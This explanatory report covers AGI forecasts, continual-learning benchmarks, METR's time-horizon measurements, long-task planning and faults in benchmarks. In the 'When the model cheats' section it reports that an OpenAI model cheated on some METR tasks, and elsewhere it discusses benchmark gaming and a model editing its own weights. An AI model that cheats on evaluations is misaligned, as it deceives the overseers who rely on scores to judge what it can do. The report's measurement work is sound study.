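Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in such a feedback loop. The loop requires AI to keep making far better use of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data through many rounds of improvement. He puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040.

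The public evidence is better on engineering than on research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code is only one input to research, so eight times the code could produce much less than eight times the progress. Anthropic also says that an AI able to design and build its own successor is "not inevitable".

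Tasks that AI can't do would also limit how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and doesn't help with the other 20%. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only five times faster. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* says that negotiating to acquire scientific papers that nobody has digitised may resist automation for some time. But people are poor at guessing which parts of research will be slow to automate. The same article notes that designing algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

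The part that matters most is probably research judgement, the ability to choose a promising question, notice that an exciting result is a mistake, and know when to abandon an idea. Kokotajlo's argument depends on AI acquiring this soon or managing without it. By Karpathy's three conditions, judgement should be one of the slower abilities to train. An AI can train hundreds of tiny models and measure each one, but testing an idea in a full-sized model can take months and an enormous amount of computing power, so it can't often practise judging which ideas will work at that scale. But a system that can try thousands of mediocre ideas may not need much judgement, provided small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

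It would count heavily against the reply if labs handed nearly all their engineering and experiments to AI and progress didn't speed up much, or if progress in coding and mathematics got faster while the weak abilities stayed where they are for several more years. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more direct test, which gives agents a series of machine-learning research problems and measures whether working on the earlier ones improves the agents' starting point, exploration and final results on the later ones. Human researchers get much of their judgement from that kind of experience, so it would be a serious problem for Kokotajlo if agents couldn't learn from it.

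### Are current methods missing something?

In April 2026, Hassabis still listed continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency as advances that AGI needs. He has since moved his forecast for AGI earlier. Four other well-known researchers also doubt that current methods are enough, but they disagree about what is missing.

LeCun objects to the basic design of language models. He argues that predicting the next word teaches a system mostly about text, which contains little of what a child or an animal learns by looking and acting. In his view, this leaves the system without a reliable model of the physical world to plan with. He wants to train systems to predict the consequences of actions instead. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes one such model, which he helped to develop. It adjusts while it is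 planning, for instance when an object weighs less than expected. His objection is strongest for definitions that include physical work, such as HLMI. It is less convincing for abstract work, since Astra does expert-level mathematics without the kind of world model he has in mind.

Marcus argues that neural networks generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data. He would combine them with explicit symbols and rules, like those in algebra or a computer program. He still holds this view in 2026. His argument is hard to judge because agents now write and run programs as they work, which partly matches the hybrid he recommends. If such agents reached AGI, he and his critics could both claim to have been right.

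François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks researchers measure the wrong thing. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and argues that with enough training data a developer can make a system skilled at almost any known task without making it better at learning new ones. This argument has been tested the most directly. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in environments it hadn't seen before, and that is harder to reconcile with Chollet's view than any result in mathematics. Even so, the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, does not call Astra AGI.

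Of the four, Karpathy has changed his tone the most. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he put AGI about a decade away. One of his objections was that reinforcement learning judges a long attempt by its final result, so it also rewards any bad steps that come before a right answer. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes him as saying on the same podcast that the models were "not there" and that the industry was pretending their output was amazing when it was "slop". By late December he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", and in May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on using Claude to speed up pretraining research. He is clearly more impressed by coding agents than he was, but he could use Claude for research every day and still think AGI is ten years away.

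In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents were sceptical that scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI. A respondent could hold this view and still expect someone to find whatever else is needed within five years. Developers have never relied on scale alone, and reinforcement learning on checked answers became a major part of training only in 2025.

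People who expect scaling and reinforcement learning to keep working can point to many supposed limits that models have already overcome, such as on-the-spot reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and short planning questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This record is good evidence about any weakness that developers can turn into practice tasks, but much weaker evidence about learning after release, because a model's weights are fixed by then, however much it practised beforehand.

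### How far has continual learning got?

A system can learn after release by changing its weights or by keeping information outside them, such as in notes it rereads later. Most current agents use outside storage, which avoids catastrophic forgetting. But the agent has to write down the right things, find them again and notice when they are out of date.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers what the labels mean should need fewer queries as it goes along. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes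 wrong.

To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it gains 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of its work kept in context. Special memory systems did worse. Giving the same model a notepad to maintain cut its gain to 18.2%, and a system called ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most of any system tested. In the tests, agents also often held on to wrong early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were incorrect.

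A stronger model isn't always a better learner. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than 20% with its full history in view on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, compared with about 24% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (the leaderboard's figures differ slightly from the paper's). This is some evidence that continual learning won't automatically improve as other abilities do. However, all these models are older than Astra, so the scores may understate what the best systems can now do.

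*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers newer models and more realistic office work. It has 120 tasks, each with five related assignments from one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. Later assignments draw on tools, files, user preferences and professional rules from the earlier ones. The models' weights stayed frozen. Agents had one chance to revise each failed submission after feedback, which raised the pass rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems. Counting revisions, the best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

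The 47.7% score understates how well the agent does on individual assignments, because failing the first one also loses the other four. A system that passed 76% of the assignments it attempted, at a constant rate from first to last, would pass about 47% of the total and finish about 25% of the tasks. The real results are close to that, so they are consistent with an agent that performs fairly well at a steady level, or with one that learns just fast enough to keep up as the assignments get harder. The overall score can't distinguish between these explanations without a comparison of agents with and without their earlier experience.

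A few researchers are working on changing the weights themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them, guided by graded answers to practice maths problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 problems it hadn't seen from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported under that procedure. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment hasn't shown that a model can build one improvement on another.

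## How well do current systems plan and finish long tasks?

The best current systems succeed about half the time on well-specified programming tasks that would take a skilled person two working days. They are much less dependable when the goal is vague or changes partway through. Long-term planning, which Hassabis listed among the things current systems lack, covers at least four abilities, and AI has improved more at some than at others.

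A long task such as organising a conference requires four abilities, and an AI system could be excellent at three of them and still fail. The organiser has to make a plan, which includes seeing that she needs a venue before she can send invitations. She has to carry out several hundred small steps without a serious error, such as printing the wrong date. She has to keep track of earlier work, so that in March she still knows which speaker asked for a wheelchair ramp in November. And if the venue floods, she has to revise the plan but keep the parts that still make sense.

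### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

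METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group chooses tasks and measures their length. The tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher usually estimates its length.

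The model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, with software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating, and the analysts fit a curve to the scores. METR (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, when plotted against the logarithm of t. The analysts choose the h and β that make the model's actual results most likely. Similar tasks count for less than unrelated ones, so 16 variations on one problem together have the weight of four separate problems.

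If h is four hours and β is 1, the curve predicts a success rate of 94% on 15-minute tasks, 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore one hour. If β were 2, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be two hours, while the 50% horizon would stay at four hours.

When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% in a 50% horizon is therefore an average across tasks of that length, not the agent's chance of success on each one. A person who keeps giving an agent the same kind of two-hour job may find it either very reliable or useless. The tasks also come with all the information needed to do them, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to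 what someone who knows the project could do.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the enlarged task set METR introduced in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
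| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Above the reliable range |

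The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. The estimated rate depends on the starting date. METR calculates a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024, which correspond to yearly growth of 3.6 times, 7 times and 17 times.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When the group added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimates for GPT-4 fell and its estimate for GPT-5 rose, so progress looked about 20% faster even though the models were the same.

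An error in the analysis also inflated some of the horizons until March 2026. The software that fitted the curves penalized steep ones, which made every curve a little too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the available tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and overstates their horizons. METR reports that removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The January figures in the table predate this correction, so they are probably somewhat high for the newest models in that group.

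A bigger problem is the shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of those under timed conditions. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, none of them over 30 hours. The tracker carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because almost no tasks remain that the model could fail.

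There are so few long tasks that a handful of them can greatly change a model's score. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, whose answers a model could have seen in training, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 is particularly good. It succeeded on every attempt at one that its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

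The measured human times are also noisy. About 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses come within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose lengths people overestimated, which exaggerates the strongest models' horizons. The March analysis suggests that correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

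Other errors make AI horizons look too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that counting only successful human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If half the professionals give up on a task, the average time of the other half understates how hard it is. Including the failures raises AI horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis, because if every task were twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon would double and the ratio between last year's model and this year's would stay the same. A bias that grows with difficulty would change the doubling time, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

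Progress can be uneven even when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, and difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive than it looks, but not the later growth in the horizon from one hour to 16.

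### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, and found that it cheated on some tasks. Metavert lists three results for the same set of attempts: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours without the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement.

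The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of how to score cheating shifts the estimate by roughly a year and a half of AI progress. Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible choice for anyone who wants the work done, since cheating leaves the task unfinished. But that gives a minimum for the model's ability, because it may have cheated on tasks it could have done honestly.

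METR published the latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

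People have also tried to infer newer models' time horizons from other scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based this on Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities, so the estimate depends on such indices still being related to time horizons as they were in the past. Naam argues that horizons on AI companies' real research work are far shorter.

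### How small errors add up

An agent may fail at a long task simply because it has more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
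|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes its longest feasible task ten times longer, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. A 99% agent can reach the same effective accuracy by noticing and repairing nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage. Much of the growth in time horizons could therefore come from agents checking their work, without getting better at planning.

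The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, turned this idea into a model of time horizons. He supposes that an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time that a task requires. Success on a task of length t is then

success rate = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. Each additional H halves the chance of success, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life. To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8, which gives t = 0.32H. A system with a 16-hour horizon should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours.

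Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam gives 4 hours, which only narrows the gap. The table compares Ord's model with a METR-style curve that passes through both measured points, with the 50% horizon set at exactly 16 hours.

| Task length | Ord's model | Curve through the measured points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% |
| 3 h 6 min | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
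| 32 hours | 25% | 36% |

The real system fails at short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict, and the curve suggests that it does better than predicted at very long ones. If agents failed mainly because they became less reliable as a task went on, we would see the opposite. Short tasks would go well, success would drop steeply with length, and the 80% horizon would be closer to the 50% one.

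Uneven ability could explain the gap. Suppose the tasks are split evenly between two kinds, and Ord's model is exactly right for each. The agent has a horizon of 64 hours on one kind and four hours on the other. Its success rate across all the tasks would then be 50% at about 12 hours and 80% at about 2.7 hours, a ratio of 0.22 instead of 0.32, which is close to the 0.19 for Mythos Preview. Uneven ability also fits GPT-5's record of always succeeding on some two-hour tasks and always failing on others. On this reading, the agent often fails because it can't do a particular kind of task, however short.

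Part of the gap probably comes from the method, though. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail at very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to over 0.2. Errors in the human completion times also push the 80% figure down and the 50% figure up, so the evidence for Ord's constant risk may be better than it looks.

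### Does performance get worse as a task goes on?

In its 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which has the same title as the paper, METR wrote that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. A direct test would give a model the plan and all the facts, and see whether it can keep carrying out the steps.

Sinha and others (2025) ran such a test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, told them at each turn which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Each turn required only looking up numbers and adding them. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

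But accuracy on each step also fell as the number of steps grew, so the risk was not constant. The researchers then altered the record of the models' previous turns to include more or fewer wrong answers. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers, perhaps because language models continue the patterns in the text they are given. Letting a model reason before each answer largely fixed this, but making the model larger did not.

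That last result matters because nearly all leading agents now reason before they act. It suggests that developers have dealt with one cause of long-run failure, and it is consistent with the Mythos Preview curve, where success doesn't collapse on longer tasks. But keeping a running total is extremely simple. On a real project, an early mistake may be a bad design decision that looks fine for days.

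### Making a plan

AI researchers have studied planning for decades with a puzzle called Blocksworld. The planner has to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time, and a program can check the plan exactly. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of a standard set of these puzzles. When they replaced the names of the blocks and moves with unrelated words, leaving the logic unchanged, it solved only 52.8%.

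A year later, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. It still did worse when the researchers disguised the words in the problems, but the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for older models. Disguising the words doesn't affect LAMA, so by this standard GPT-5's planning still depended partly on familiar language. The short planning questions in the August 2026 ability profiles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the other systems, are further evidence that this weakness has been shrinking.

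Models can also now work through more steps without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra without a chain of thought, the text in which a model normally reasons before it answers, and estimates a 50% horizon of between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier forecast that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Astra did especially well on tasks where each step depends on the one before. This horizon isn't comparable with METR's, because the tasks are different, but an agent that can take several dependent steps without writing them down should need less help to make a short plan.

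All these problems state the goal precisely. Much of the work in planning a real project is deciding what the goal should be and what is worth trying first, and models do far worse at this. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations shows that the ability to order a known set of steps doesn't help much in deciding which project is worth the effort. It doesn't show that models can't plan ordinary work, because designing a useful evaluation is hard for most professionals too.

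### Keeping track over a simulated year

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can stay coherent over a long task made up of simple steps. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, and has to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Backlund and Petersson (2025), who created the benchmark at Andon Labs, found that the best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. In some of these, the model misread the delivery schedule, tried to stock products that hadn't arrived, and then went off on tangents from which it rarely recovered.

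When the agents failed, they usually still had the information they needed but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A long simulation overflows a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to at once, but the failures showed no clear relation to when the window filled up.

A later version, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 on average and Opus 4.6, in February 2026, with about $8,000. That is a large improvement for models released less than three months apart, and newer models have probably gone further. Still, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Opus 4.6 finished with about an eighth of that, a poor result for a system that could already do half of METR's 12-hour programming tasks. Most of the shortfall at that level probably comes from mediocre decisions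 about suppliers and prices, since an agent that lost track of its business entirely would probably not make a profit.

Agents remember better within one job than between jobs. In the continual-learning tests, they gained only modestly from earlier experience. A large context window and some notes may be enough for tasks of a day or two, but probably not for a job that lasts a year.

### Time horizons outside programming

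Software may be close to the best case for AI, because developers train models heavily on it. METR has compared horizons in several fields and found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the software horizon is 16 hours, a horizon three orders of magnitude shorter is about a minute.

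In the group's comparison from July 2025, horizons on many coding and reasoning benchmarks were an hour or more, while those for operating a computer through its screen were only about two minutes. Planning wasn't the main reason for the gap. An agent that misjudges where a button is will fail at a two-minute job that needs hardly any planning, and poor tools for clicking and typing may have made the results worse.

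Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that computer use has improved a lot since the 2025 comparison, though that comparison used an earlier version of the test, so the two results don't measure progress directly. Converting Astra's score into a time horizon would require knowing how long people take on the tasks it passed and failed. The score does show that operating a computer through its screen is no longer a nearly complete barrier. Astra's much lower score on the business workflows in AutomationBench suggests that longer office jobs are still difficult even when a system can operate the software.

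### Long projects that AI has finished

Some completed projects are far longer than any task in METR's set. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work for more than 30 hours and build an entire chat application similar to Slack without human intervention (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). More recently, the company used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (thezvi, *AI #196*). The port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

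Claude worked on the chat application for 30 hours, but that figure can't be compared with a horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take humans. At the time, the best model METR had measured was GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks. Both claims can be true, because a company can announce its most impressive project without counting failed attempts, whereas a horizon is an average over successes and failures.

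The proof and the port were also unusually easy to check. Lean rejects any shortened proof that contains a mistake, and a port must match the behaviour of an existing program. An agent can therefore check each change and undo it if it broke something. That keeps errors from accumulating, which is why a project of half a million lines can succeed even though an agent often fails at a two-day task. Splitting up the work also helps, and much of a port consists of files that agents can translate separately. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could share them out.

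The amount of human supervision matters more than the number of lines of code. Anthropic says nobody intervened in the chat application project, though somebody chose it and described what to build. The size of the other two projects and the speed of the port don't show how often people gave directions or repaired the results, so neither is good evidence of what Claude or any other system can do alone.

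Agents do less well on routine work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and the company says people remain central to its research. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments and often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes.

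### Revising a plan

None of the successes above required a system to revise its goal much. METR's tasks are well specified from the start. They do require an agent to change its approach, since debugging a complicated program means trying something, seeing a new problem appear and remembering what has already failed. An agent that couldn't do this at all would never have reached a time horizon of several hours. Many real projects also require adapting to a new goal, because a client or manager can change it halfway through.

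Agents do poorly on the few tests that bear on this. In the continual-learning tests, they often held on to early beliefs that feedback had contradicted, and they gained little from a chance to revise failed work. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 does show that it can work out unfamiliar rules by acting and seeing what happens. But learning the rules of a new game is easier in one respect than noticing that the rules of an old one have changed, because the agent has no earlier belief to give up.

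A better test would give agents a few dozen two-day projects and change one requirement halfway through in half the runs. In the other runs, agents would get the final requirements at the start. If they finished 50% of the projects with fixed requirements and 20% of those with a change, most of the difference would be due to difficulty revising a plan rather than to weak programming.

For now, revising a plan is the clearest weakness of the four. Keeping track of earlier work is a serious weakness in jobs that last months, but much less so in those that last a day. Carrying out many steps has improved the most, at least where software can catch the errors. If Hassabis's complaint about planning refers to finding a sequence of moves towards a fixed goal, it is out of date, because GPT-5 could already do that about as well as a specialised planner. The complaint still holds for choosing the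 goal, since METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed.

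## How far can benchmark scores be trusted?

A benchmark score is good evidence that a system can do the kind of task the benchmark contains, but much weaker evidence that it could do somebody's job. People disagree about how much weaker. Benchmark trends suggest that OpenAI's best system in autumn 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine hours. One analysis of the company's own research work puts that length at 16 minutes. Faults in the tests could explain some of the gap, although they can make a system look weaker as well as stronger.

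### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. A model has to fix each bug, and hidden tests check the fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which it chose because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test can require a function name that the bug report doesn't mention.

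That comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A system that fixed every bug but failed all 82 would score 84%, so the faulty tests understate what good systems can do. They also make a score well above 84% slightly suspicious, because the model may have had prior information about the tests. OpenAI audited only the part of the benchmark that models were failing, so its results don't show that most of the benchmark is broken.

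In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its expert-level mathematics benchmark, to address errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. Errors in an answer key usually make scores understate a model's ability, because correct solutions are marked wrong.

### Training on the test

If a model has seen the questions and answers during training, its score overstates its ability. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

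Leaked answers distort scores most on hard tests. Suppose a model can fix 60 of 100 bugs unaided and has memorised the fixes for 20 bugs chosen at random. It could already fix about 12 of those 20, so the leak raises its score only from 60% to 68%. A weaker model, for which the test is harder, might fix only 10 bugs unaided, and the same leak would raise its score from 10% to 28%. This is a problem because hard tests are the ones people cite as evidence of new abilities.

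Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Epoch revealed in December 2024 that OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to almost all the questions. That doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them, but the public had only the company's word that it hadn't.

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. *How to game the METR plot* describes how this could raise a model's time horizon. METR had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of late 2025, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. Getting nine right instead of seven would raise the success rate in that range from 50% to 64%. If the extra training made the model better at cybersecurity in general, the score would be a fair measure of its cybersecurity ability but misleading about its ability at other work. Bengio, Clare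 and Prunkl say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real applications.

### The software around the model

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, the day of its release, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing context.

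After each move in a game, the harness determines what the model will see next. If it drops the model's earlier reasoning, the model has to work out again what it had concluded about the rules, so it plays worse, as a person would if their notes vanished after every move.

Both scores are useful, for different purposes. The standard harness is the right choice for comparing Astra with Opus 5 or measuring progress since March, but it understates what Astra can do for a customer whose software preserves its reasoning. A score can also overstate a model's abilities if a developer builds a harness around one test and then quotes the result as if it applied to everything else.

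Harnesses matter outside games as well. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* claims that much of the improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing them. According to a reply to the post, METR had tested both. If the claim about harnesses is right, a statement about what a model can do is incomplete unless it also names the harness.

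### Running out of hard questions

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, which Astra scored on a corrected version of the test. The corrections can't explain much of the increase. A score of 5% on the original 50 problems means two or three right answers. Even if 42% of those problems were faulty and the model missed all of them for that reason, it would have scored only about 10% on the rest.

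Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best systems now score so close to the maximum that their scores don't show which is better. A much better model released next year could gain only a couple of points, so a graph of the scores would make progress appear to have stopped.

Scores near the maximum also make other estimates less stable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in its set, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The usual curve fits such scores poorly, which is part of why the resulting estimate had such a wide range.

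METR had the same difficulty. Its enlarged task set was already nearly saturated by February 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), and METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR's David Rein stresses that the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is "extremely noisy."

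Whether a test is saturated depends on how reliable the system has to be. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Claude Mythos Preview saturated METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate. The tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. He is right, and the 95% figure matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

Scores on a saturated test can't be compared directly with scores on its replacement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

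### Measuring the wrong thing

A benchmark can avoid all these faults and still fail to measure the ability it is named for. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but lacked a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

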